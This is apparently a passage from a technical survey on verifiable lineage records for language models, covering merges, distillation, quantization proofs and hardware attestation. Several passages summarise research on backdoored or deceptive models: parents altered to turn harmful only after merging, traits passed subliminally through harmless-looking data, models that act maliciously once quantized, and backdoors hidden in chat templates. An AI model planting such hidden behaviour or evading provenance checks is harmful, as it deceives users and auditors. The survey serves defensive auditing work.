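A statement about history carries over to M if it holds for every ancestor. For example, if both parents' records prove that no stage used a certain dataset, the same is true of M, provided the merge itself didn't use it. Totals need more care because adding the computing power in R's record to that in R′'s record would count any shared stages twice.

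Behaviour doesn't carry over in the same way, because a network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, and averaging the weights doesn't average these products. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two parallel paths, each of which multiplies the input by two weights in turn. If both weights are 1 on the first path and 0 on the second, the network returns its input unchanged, and it still does if the paths are swapped. Averaging these two versions makes every weight 0.5, and the merged network returns only half the input, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Checkpoints trained from the same base rarely differ this much, but a property that an auditor has proved of both parents can still fail in the merged model.

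The developer has to test M itself for safety, because the parents' test results don't reliably predict how safe it will be. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-tuned models with its own base and found that scores on a toxicity test fell towards the base's level. It argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base alone, which fits those results but isn't a general rule. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), deliberately altered parents passed safety tests individually, yet the share of harmful responses rose from 1.9% to as much as 85.4% after merging.

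Faults don't necessarily carry over either. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% in the original to 0.8%. A customer who saw only a list of parents would wrongly conclude that the merged model had inherited the toxic parent's fault, so the record has to include the coefficients and their signs.

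Current records of merges contain much less. The example in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists two base models without coefficients. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), a study of how developers reuse models, kept only each merged model's most downloaded parent to avoid counting the same model several times. That is reasonable for statistics, but it leaves the other parents out of the model's lineage. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes that every transformation of a model produce an authenticated record. For a merge, this record could name all the parents and coefficients, but customers would have to trust whoever signed it.

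## Distilled models: learning from a teacher's outputs

A merged model contains its parents' weights, so a verifier can check a merge by adding commitments. *Distillation* passes abilities from one model to another without copying weights. The *student* model learns to imitate the *teacher* model by training on material the teacher supplies. Suppose another company's model T wrote all the conversations for the supervised stage that turned B into S. S is then T's student, although the stage doesn't use T's weights.

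### How a student learns

In its simplest form, distillation is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote.

The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, which gives the student more information than the one token that appears there. These probabilities take up a lot of storage. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses Pythia models with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. With that vocabulary and two bytes per probability, the developer would have to commit to about 51 terabytes of data for a million sequences of 512 tokens. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens at each position would reduce this to about 20 gigabytes.

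In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. Tang and colleagues minimize the average, over all positions, of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

where $p_S(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. The sum is zero when the two agree everywhere. As in reinforcement learning, the text doesn't exist until the stage runs.

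### Where the proof stops

The stage proof for S shows that running the declared procedure on the committed conversations turned B into S. The proof would be equally valid if people or a different model had written those conversations. Namazi and colleagues make the same criticism of training proofs in general.

On-policy distillation allows a stronger statement because the proof can include computing the teacher's probabilities from T's committed weights, just as a proof of preference training can include the reference model. T then becomes a side input with its own commitment. However, making this proof requires T's weights. A developer who only rents access to T has just the numbers that T's endpoint returned, and the proof can't show where those came from.

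### Showing who wrote the data

T's provider could attach a proof of inference to each text, showing that a committed model produced it. Liang and colleagues report that proving the loss on a 512-token sequence takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Their figure applies here because proving a loss takes the same forward pass, which yields the model's prediction at every position of a finished text. At that rate, a million sequences would take a little over four years on one prover.

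Newer systems are much faster. Solberg proved 16,384 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 253 seconds on one GPU. If shorter sequences take the same time per token, proving a million of them would take about three months and cost about $5,500 at Solberg's GPU price. The 31,250 proofs would total 7.8 terabytes, and checking them would take one processor core almost ten days. This system leaks a secret model's weights after roughly 20,000 proofs, so at this scale it suits only teachers with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights and could process the same amount of text in about 54 days, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token.

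The teacher also has to generate the data using the proof system's integer arithmetic. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the ordinary version at only 86.3% of positions, so a developer generally can't prove the origin of a dataset that the ordinary version has already generated.

A signature takes very little computation by comparison. The provider signs each output together with its prompt, or signs one Merkle root for the whole dataset, and the training proof shows that the committed data match what was signed. Song objects to signed receipts in general because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. For example, a provider could sign a cheaper model's output as T's. The objection is weaker when the provider and the developer are separate companies, because the provider gains little by helping the developer lie about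 its data. When they are the same company, the signature is no better evidence than the developer's own claim.

If the developer declares that T wrote the data but doesn't prove it, the verifier has to trust the developer. A dated declaration is still somewhat useful, because the developer can't later change it unnoticed.

Probabilities may take less computation to check. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that the logarithms of a model's output probabilities lie on a high-dimensional ellipse that identifies the model. A verifier who knows the ellipse can test each output without the prompt or the full weights. The paper compares its protocol to authentication with a shared secret key, so the protocol seems better suited to an auditor whom T's provider trusts than to the public.

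Even a perfect proof that T produced an output can mislead. A developer could ask T to repeat a passage word for word, then validly prove that T produced it. The developer could also have T generate a hundred answers to each question and keep only the one they prefer. The record therefore needs to include the prompts and the selection rule, and the developer should commit to both before T generates any outputs.

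### Why the teacher matters when the data look harmless

Even a customer who can inspect the conversations has a reason to care which model wrote them. Experiments on *subliminal learning* show that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated and extended their experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They made a teacher by giving an ordinary model a system prompt (an instruction that users don't see) saying that it loved a particular animal or person. The teacher then continued 30,000 sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the results. They also trained a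 control student on numbers that the model had written without the system prompt.

In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect. Inspecting the data would have given little warning. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling a teacher's numbers from the control's, where guessing scores 0.50.

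The teacher in this experiment had the same weights as the control's teacher, so a weight commitment alone would not distinguish them. The lineage record also has to include the teacher's system prompt.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between models with different starting weights. A simplified version of their explanation uses a model whose output is $w\cdot x$, the sum of its inputs multiplied by its weights. Let the teacher's weights be B plus a change $\Delta$, and let the student start from B. One gradient update on the squared error for any input $x$ moves the student by $\eta(\Delta\cdot x)x$, and

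$$\Delta\cdot\big[\eta(\Delta\cdot x)x\big] = \eta(\Delta\cdot x)^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If $\Delta = (0, 1)$, $x = (1, 1)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, the update takes B from (0.50, −1.25) to (0.60, −1.15), so the second weight moves a tenth of the way to the teacher's value. A student that starts from different weights also has to correct its other differences from the teacher, which can move it with or against the teacher's change. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues similarly that the student needs the internal structures that turned the teacher's bias into a pattern in the data.

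Tang and colleagues have since shown that the student and teacher don't need a shared start, although it makes a large difference when students learn from numbers. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
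|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million weights. With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In the Pythia tests, a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage. The tests mostly used small models and harmless preferences, and some of the strongest transfers through number data came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability. Still, a customer can't rule out subliminal transfer just because T and S come from different companies.

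Traits can also persist beyond the first student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained on numbers from its predecessor. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untreated base model never mentioned them. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation also stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activations still showed a shift in the teachers' direction, which a test of behaviour alone would have missed. The rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three original teachers for how much of their output passed the filter.

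### Looking for an undeclared parent

If the developer hides T, the commitments won't show it, but outsiders can still compare the models' behaviour. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model was derived from another by fine-tuning or a similar change. They send both models the same random prompts, count how often the first token of the answers matches, and repeat the comparison with unrelated control models in place of the suspected parent. The test reports a relationship only if the suspected parent matches significantly more often than every control. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of reported relationships that were real fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on another.

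That test looks for a parent that supplied weights. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for a teacher. They take text from each candidate teacher and calculate

$$\text{score} = \ell_R - \ell_S,$$

where $\ell_S$ is the student's average loss on the text and $\ell_R$ is the loss of a reference model, ideally the student before distillation. If T's text has a loss of 1.5 under B and 1.2 under S, T scores 0.3. The candidate with the highest score is the likeliest teacher. A lineage record would help with this test because it names B, the best possible reference.

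When the true teacher was among the candidates, the method identified it for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained and for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Deciding whether the candidates included the teacher at all was harder. Accuracy was 83% for new students of teachers the researchers had used to set the threshold, and 60.5% for teachers they had not used. In the second case, when they removed the true teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. Given only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified it as the teacher.

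A provider can make detection easier by planting a signal in its model's outputs. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose the teacher's tokens so that a student trained on them can be detected, even if its architecture is unknown. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), students trained on watermarked text improved about as much as those trained on clean text, so a developer wouldn't notice the watermark from the student's scores. However, Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can often weaken or remove such marks.

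All these results are evidence of parentage but not proof, because two models can also resemble each other if they learned from similar data or from the same third model. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the developer doesn't adapt its model to evade the test, and *Stemma* (2026), a similar test, assumes that the provider doesn't know which prompts the tester will use. The published error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well these tests work against a developer who is trying to hide something, whereas the soundness of a stage proof holds even against such a developer.

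A dispute between OpenAI and DeepSeek shows how hard it is to settle whether one model was trained on another's outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, which its terms forbid for competing products. When DeepSeek's researchers published their R1 model in *Nature* that September, they replied that they had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in their pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, later tested R1 and found OpenAI's o1 near the top of the candidate teachers, along with Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. They call these results preliminary, and the finding deserves caution, especially because o1 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, which the method needed in tests on models distilled from R1.

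A lineage record would have narrowed this dispute but not settled it. If DeepSeek had committed to its datasets, an auditor could have searched the data from the later training stages for large collections of o1's answers. But a commitment to a dataset doesn't show who wrote the web pages in it, so DeepSeek could hardly have proved that none of its data came from OpenAI's models.

### What a student descends from

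Researchers define descent between models in two ways. For Nikolić and colleagues, a child is a modified version of its parent. Vo and colleagues define a lineage as a chain of models in which each produces the next one's training data. Vo and colleagues' ten generations are siblings under the first definition, because they are all children of one base model, but they form a single line under the second, and the preference for owls was passed down that line.

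A lineage record should keep both relations and label them differently. In the graph used earlier, a solid arrow leads from B to S and a dashed arrow from T to S. A student trained from random weights has no parent in the first sense, but it still has a teacher. The entry for the dashed arrow should give

- T's weight commitment and system prompt, with a link to T's own record if one exists;
- whether T supplied text, probabilities or grades;
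- the prompts and the rule for selecting outputs;
- whether a proof, a signature or only a declaration connects T to the data.

The developer can truthfully state that no stage from B to S used a banned dataset, even if T learned from that dataset and repeated parts of it in the conversations. A promise to exclude a dataset must therefore specify whether it also covers the teachers and their teachers. The developer usually can't know which models wrote text collected from the web, so the record should list that part of the ancestry as unknown.

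## Quantization and changes of number format

In the example, the last operation before deployment is *quantization*, which rounds each weight of the merged model M to 4 bits to produce Q. Q is a different model from M and can behave differently, so the record needs a proof of this step too, even though it adds no new parent.

Rounding also affects the earlier stages, though less visibly. Developers train on GPUs, which mostly use floating-point numbers, while most proof systems need fixed-point ones. A developer who trains in floating point and proves in fixed point can end up with a valid proof about weights that differ slightly from the trained ones.

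### Why floating-point results vary

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and a record of where the point goes. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In a format with three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

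A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the split depends on the hardware. *Verde* (2025) explains that even two GPUs from the same manufacturer can give different results for the same program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that such differences are large enough to invalidate many mathematical proofs that a neural network is safe.

In fixed-point arithmetic at scale 1,000, the same sum is 1000 + 4 + 4 = 1008 in any order. The program rounds only at the steps specified in the procedure, so every update has one correct result.

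Fixed-point calculations also take far less work to prove. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, compared the two formats on the seven large matrix products in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, for a single token. With 16-bit integers, the proofs took 95 seconds. With floating-point numbers, they would have taken an estimated 33.9 hours and 73 to 139 times as much memory. The model has 48 such blocks, and a training update also needs a backward pass.

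### When the proof covers different weights

Suppose the developer trains B in floating point, then repeats the updates in fixed-point arithmetic to prove them. At scale 16, B is stored as (8, −20). The first update should lower the first weight by 0.02, but that is 0.32 of a unit and rounds to zero, so the weight stays at 8 however many updates follow. The second weight moves to −19 and then to −18, where it stops because the next change would be only 0.44 of a unit. The fixed-point run therefore stops at (0.50, −1.125), while the floating-point run keeps approaching the lowest point of the loss, (0.30, −0.85). At scale 256, the fixed-point run would bring each weight within 0.02 of its value at the lowest point.

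Real systems use much finer scales, but small differences can still grow because each update depends on the weights from the previous one. Jia and colleagues repeated a training run and showed how much hardware noise alone can change the weights. A developer who has already finished a long stage in floating point therefore can't expect the fixed-point computation in a proof to produce the same weights.

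The most reliable remedy is to train in the proof's arithmetic from the start of the stage and release the resulting weights. This may make the model slightly worse. In Akgül and colleagues' system, fixed-point arithmetic and simplified functions raised perplexity by 2–3%.

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of a model tolerate low precision in integer arithmetic. With 8-bit weights, perplexity stayed below about 1.2 times its original value. With 8-bit activations, the intermediate results passed between layers, it rose more than tenfold in most of the nine models, and most needed at least 12 or 14 bits. Some models also failed because of a single lookup table. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs to an inverse square root ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so a table with 65,536 entries had one entry per unit, and 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. Tables of this size made the model's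 perplexity about 1,500 times too high, and tables with 256 times as many entries brought it back to normal.

Extra precision does not necessarily make proving much slower. For three versions of GPT-2, proving took about the same time with 8 bits as with 16. But the numbers have to fit into the proof system's field, and large tables slow the prover down. Enlarging two of GPT-2 Small's tables from $2^{16}$ to $2^{24}$ entries made its proof 2.6 times slower. These tests covered only the forward pass, and training probably needs more precision because its updates are often tiny compared with the weights.

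A developer who wants to keep floating-point training could instead prove the floating-point operations directly. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) describes ZIP, which does this for inference in standard 64-bit floating point. ZIP makes the part of the proof covering nonlinear functions up to a thousand times smaller, but it was tested on small standard datasets, such as images of handwritten digits.

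The declared procedure would also have to fix the order of additions in every sum. *Verde* provides replacements for common operations that keep this order the same on different hardware. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the trainer calculates at higher precision, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in close cases so that an auditor can copy the choice. Both methods help someone who re-runs the training, but they don't make floating-point operations easier to prove.

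### Proofs that allow for rounding errors

Another option is to prove that a result is close to the correct one. The forged checkpoint logs are an example of why a system that tolerates errors needs a guarantee that those errors can't add up and lead it to accept a badly wrong result.

Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, provided such a guarantee for sums. In November 2026, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extended it to whole computations made of additions and multiplications. Their protocol proves that a claimed output $y$ is close to the exact output $C(x)$, although neither the prover nor the verifier computes exactly. It has two thresholds, $\Delta_0 < \Delta$:

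- if $|y - C(x)| \le \Delta_0$, the verifier always accepts an honest prover;
- if $|y - C(x)| > \Delta$, the verifier rejects any prover with high probability.

If a sumcheck verifier tolerates small errors, a false polynomial can pass by nearly agreeing with the true one at the random point, as well as by agreeing exactly. Suppose a cheating prover's polynomial differs from the true one by $X^{10}$. The difference is 1 at $X = 1$ but less than 0.001 at $X = 0.5$, where it could pass for a rounding error.

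Das and colleagues solve this by drawing the random points from the unit circle, the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero, where $X^{10}$ always has size 1. Other polynomials can still be small near particular points on the circle, but the paper proves that a random point rarely falls there. It then sets the permitted error for each check, working from the last to the first, so that a large error in the output will almost certainly remain too large to pass.

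For computations with a regular enough structure, the verifier's work grows with the input size and the number of successive layers, but only slightly with the total number of operations. Given accurate intermediate values, the prover needs on the order of $S \log S$ operations to produce its messages for a computation with $S$ gates.

The result is theoretical, and several obstacles remain before it could be used to prove training. A language model also uses exponentials, divisions and square roots, which the developer would have to approximate by additions and multiplications. The protocol checks one output number, while a training update produces one for each weight. If the error lies between the two thresholds, the verifier may accept or reject. The gap between the thresholds can be enormous, because the number of extra digits that the analysis requires of an honest prover grows roughly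 in proportion to the number of layers, and each training update adds layers to the computation.

In the zero-knowledge version, the data the parties exchange grows almost in proportion to the size of the secret input, which for a training stage would include the weights. The proof for a large model would therefore be at least roughly as long as the model.

Even if all these problems were solved, the developer could still move the weights by up to $\Delta$ at each link in the chain, so exact fixed-point training remains the better choice for joining stages.

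### Proving the rounding of M

The merged model M has the weights (0.625, −1.125). To round them to 4 bits, the developer replaces each weight with a whole-number *code* from −7 to 7 and stores one scale for converting the codes back. By the usual formula, which Yoon and colleagues give, the scale is the largest weight's size divided by the largest code:

$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1} = \frac{1.125}{7} \approx 0.161,$$

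where $b$ is the number of bits. Dividing the weights by $s$ gives (3.89, −7), so the codes of Q are (4, −7). When the server runs Q, it multiplies them by $s$ and gets (0.643, −1.125). The first weight is off by 0.018, well below half a scale step, which is 0.080.

The proof has to show that every error is at most half a step. Fractions are awkward in a proof, so the developer uses M's form at scale 16, (10, −18), and multiplies out the denominators. The condition for each weight $w$ and its code $q$ becomes

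$$-18 \le 2(7w - 18q) < 18.$$

The code 4 passes, because 2(70 − 72) = −4. The codes 3 and 5 give 32 and −40, so they fail. For the second weight, the code −7 gives 0. As in the merge proof, the range includes only one of its endpoints, so a weight halfway between two codes has a single correct code. Liao and colleagues use the same kind of check within their training proofs, with a table that lists the permitted rounding errors.

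This condition isn't enough by itself. As with a merge, field arithmetic can wrap around and let a wrong value pass, so the developer also has to prove that each code lies between −7 and 7. The proof must also constrain the scale. If the developer could set it to 3, both weights would round to zero with errors below half a step, and a proof that checked only the errors would accept a model whose weights were all zero. Here the proof has to show that no weight in M exceeds 18 units in size and that at least one is exactly that size. Real files usually store a separate scale for each small block of weights, so the developer repeats this check for every block.

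Nobody appears to have timed such a proof for a whole language model, but a rough estimate is possible from Solberg's figures. Each rounding in that system requires one committed value and two table lookups. A proof for 16,384 tokens contained about 700 billion lookups and took 398 seconds on one GPU. Rounding 13 billion weights would require about 26 billion lookups, which would take roughly 15 seconds at the same rate. Tying the proof to a file hash of M would take much longer, about 20 minutes by the earlier estimate.

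### Methods that use calibration data

Plain rounding treats each weight separately. Many developers get better results by first running sample texts, the *calibration data*, through the model to learn which errors matter most.

GPTQ, a widely used method of this type, rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Suppose the scale step is 1, the weights are (0.4, 0.4), and both inputs are always 1 in the calibration data, so the correct output is 0.8. Plain rounding gives (0, 0) and an output of 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and adds the missing 0.4 to the second, which becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The output is then 1, which is much closer, but the second code is 0.6 steps from the original weight, so this honestly computed result would fail the half-step check. The developer also has to prove the adjustments, which requires a forward pass over the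 calibration data and the matrix calculations that spread each error over the other weights.

Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply large activations, and scales the activations down to match. A weight of 0.4 would round to 0, but doubling it gives 0.8, which rounds to 1 and represents 0.5 after halving. AWQ uses the calibration data to search for good scaling factors. Once the developer has fixed them, the remaining step is plain rounding of the rescaled weights, so the developer could declare the factors in the record as constants, like the coefficients of a merge, without proving the search. The record should limit the size of the factors, since an extreme one could distort the weights.

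With either method, the calibration data become a side input that the developer should commit to in advance. Some quantized models also depend on constants outside the weights. Solberg's conversion program uses 1,024 tokens of technical text to set the activation scales, and the verifier needs a second published hash covering these scales and all the lookup tables.

### Repeating a quantization instead of proving it

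If M is public, a customer may not need a proof, because anyone can repeat the rounding and compare the files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often this is possible for 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. By a generous count, the full-precision weights and any calibration results were available for 148 of them, but none recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization reliably.

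One missing item was a compiler setting that controls rounding. When a program multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the processor may round once at the end or after each operation. The difference can change which scale the program picks for a block, which changes the codes. With the single-rounding option switched off, two types of processor produced identical files, and perplexity changed by only 0.06%.

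Reproducing a quantized file also depends on knowing the format of each weight matrix. Many "4-bit" files use *mixed precision*, keeping some sensitive matrices at 5, 6 or even 32 bits. The usual label, such as Q4_K_M, doesn't fully specify each matrix's format. The publisher of a small Qwen model offered it in 23 quantized versions. Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of them from the labels alone, but they reproduced all 23 after copying the list of formats from the published files. In a test on four repositories, supplying both the compiler setting and this list reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit.

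Publishing the calibration text doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the quantized file exactly. Liu and Tsai ran the same text through the same model to recompute the importance scores that guide the rounding. None of the 186 sets matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.006%. Quantizing with the recomputed scores changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors. The record therefore needs a hash of the scores themselves.

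Solberg's program has a milder form of the same problem. Two runs produced identical results, but the program uses some floating-point arithmetic, so on other hardware a weight very close to the midpoint between two codes could round the other way. A customer might then find a mismatch even though nobody cheated. A conversion defined entirely in integers would avoid this and would also be easier to prove when M is secret.

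### Rounding during training, and pruning

In *quantization-aware training*, the model calculates its outputs with rounded weights while the optimizer updates an unrounded copy. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so rounding gives no useful gradient, and the training program passes the gradient through as if the rounding weren't there. The provenance record can treat this as an ordinary training stage, as long as the declared procedure includes the rounding rule and this treatment of the gradient. The developer still has to prove the final rounding of the unrounded copy. The roundings during training should add little to the proving time, because the forward and backward passes take up most of it.

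*Pruning* makes a model smaller by setting some weights to zero. If $w$ is the original weight and $w'$ the pruned one, the developer can prove that

$$w'(w' - w) = 0,$$

which holds only if $w'$ is either zero or unchanged. Pruning M to (0, −1.125) passes. This takes a single multiplication per weight, but it lets the developer pick the weights to remove, which is one free choice for each of billions of weights. The procedure therefore needs a rule, such as removing the smallest half, and the developer can prove it with a cut-off and a count, as for the trimming step in a TIES merge. Methods that choose weights with calibration data, or adjust the remaining ones, raise the same issues as GPTQ. If the developer removes whole rows or columns, the matrices change shape, so the record has to list which ones are gone.

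### Changes of file format

Splitting a checkpoint into several files, renaming its tensors or moving it into another format can leave every weight unchanged. If the weights are public, a customer can re-run a deterministic converter and compare its output with the published file. Liu and Tsai did this for one Qwen model and reproduced the published 16-bit GGUF file bit for bit on a different machine. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata.

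Hashing each tensor separately is therefore more practical than relying on one hash of the whole file. The metadata should have its own hash because it can affect the model's behavior. It includes the chat template, which is the text that a program puts around users' messages. Liu and Tsai cite research in which attackers hid a backdoor in the template without changing the weights.

If the weights are secret, outsiders can't re-run the converter to check the conversion. A weight commitment made under a written encoding rule depends on the weights' values and order, not on how a file stores them, so it stays the same after the conversion and the developer has nothing to prove. If the record contains only file hashes, the developer has to prove that both files hold the same weights. For 13 billion weights, this would take about 40 minutes at the hashing speed estimated earlier.

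Converting weights between two 16-bit formats can lose information, even when it looks lossless. Many checkpoints use bfloat16, which can store numbers much closer to zero than the older float16 can. Converting from bfloat16 to float16 keeps most weights exactly, but those closer to zero than about 0.000008 can lose digits, and the smallest become zero. The record should treat this conversion as a rounding stage.

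### Behaviour that changes on rounding

Rounding can change a model's answers even when its general ability hardly suffers. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B often ranks a different next token first than the original does. Safety behaviour can change too, so it needs separate tests. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) measures how often quantized copies of public chat models comply with harmful requests.

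The change can also be deliberate. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that someone can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but behaves maliciously once a user rounds its weights. Liu and Tsai cite later research that found the same for GGUF files. They point out that repeating the quantization can't expose such a model, because the rounding is done correctly. A proof of the rounding would pass for the same reason.

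Proofs of the earlier stages give some protection, since they limit the developer to declared procedures and data that others can review. They don't help if the base checkpoint already had the fault. The developer therefore has to run safety tests on Q itself, and each result should be recorded with Q's commitment instead of M's. A test of one rounded version doesn't cover the others, so each of the K2 Team's 23 compressed builds would need a separate test. Users who download M and round it themselves may be running a version that nobody has tested.

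## Records in which some stages are proved and others only attested or claimed

A long training stage can take months to prove, and reinforcement learning has no proof system yet, so a developer who wants to publish a lineage record soon will have to support some stages with weaker evidence. The value of the proofs then depends on which stages lack one.

### Replacing a stage's output with any weights at all

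A customer can find out what the proofs still establish by supposing that the developer replaced the output of the unproved stage with arbitrary weights, such as those of the unrelated model U. Conclusions that would still hold rest on the proofs alone, and the others depend on the weaker evidence.

| The only unproved stage | What the proofs still establish | What depends on other evidence |
|---|---|---|
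| Pretraining of B | Q came from B by the declared stages | how B's developer made it, and from what data |
| Preference training, S → P | S came from B, and R came from P | that P came from S |
| Training of the reward model V | Q came from B, with V as the grader | what V rewards, and what data shaped it |
| Rounding, M → Q | M came from B | everything about Q |

The last row is the worst case because users never run M. The deployed weights could be anything, no matter how many valid proofs lead to M.

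A gap in the middle is almost as damaging, because proving a later stage doesn't repair it. In the two-weight example, one correct supervised update starting from (3.30, 2.32) ends at U, so a developer who can choose the starting weights can practically choose the result. A merge with one unproved parent is no better. If R is (8, −20) at scale 16 and the developer presents (88, 84) as R′, their correctly computed average is (48, 32), which is U again. A difference proof would help here, because it limits the developer to weights close to a known checkpoint.

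Leaving the base checkpoint B unproved weakens the record least. If B is a public download with a dated hash, a customer can test it directly, and the later proofs show what the developer did to it.

### Evidence from hardware

An attestation is a signed statement that certain software ran on certain inputs. Hardware can produce one with little extra computation, whereas Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, cite proofs of logistic regression that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training. For the example's preference stage, it would work like this:

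1. The developer starts an isolated virtual machine on a processor with a suitable security feature, such as Intel's TDX. The processor hashes the software that the machine starts with.
2. The training program inside the machine hashes S, the preference data and the settings, trains the model, and hashes P.
3. The processor's security system signs a report that contains all these hashes, using a key that Intel has certified.
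4. The customer checks the signature and compares the software hash with that of a program that experts have reviewed.

The customer has to trust Intel, because anyone who had its keys could sign a report about a run that never happened. The customer also has to trust whoever can physically reach the server. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, which is reasonable when a company rents a machine and fears other software on it. In a lineage record, though, the developer is the one who might cheat, and it may keep the server in its own building. The attestation is more convincing if an independent company runs the servers.

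The report also describes only the software that the machine started with. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit a flaw in a training library to replace the weights after the program has hashed them, without changing the report. Their system, EVOLVE, adds a monitor that checks nearly every write to memory while the program runs and records any change to the output by unauthorized code. With EVOLVE, answering a request took 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. These figures are a poor guide to how much such monitoring would slow the training of a language model.

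Atlas, the system by Spoczynski and colleagues, joins attested stages into a chain. After each stage, Atlas signs hashes of the inputs and outputs, along with the hash of the attestation that came with each input. A customer can follow these hashes back from the finished model to the original data. Atlas stores the attestations in a public log where nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed. In preliminary tests on BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results, Atlas added less than 8% to training time.

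Atlas's security analysis assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, that the log's operator is honest and that everyone manages their keys well. It too leaves out physical attacks. Atlas also covers GPUs only partly, although they do most of the computation in training a language model. It protects data moving between the processor and the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues expect fuller coverage only from GPUs that can attest to their own computations. The customer would then have to trust the GPU's maker as well.

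Older hardware can provide a simpler record. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a startup. It uses a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a security component that most servers have. While the server starts up, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and system files. It later binds these to the fine-tuning data, the procedure and the final weights. The demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with a virtual TPM, which Microsoft supplies as software, so a customer has to trust Microsoft, although Aguirre and Millet present this as a way to avoid relying on a trusted third party.

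AICert works only for fine-tuning on public data, and no outsider had audited it when Aguirre and Millet described it. They overstate what it can show when they write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoor. The record identifies the data, but correct training on poisoned data can still plant a backdoor, and they list the detection of poisoned data as unfinished work.

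### Signed statements and bare claims

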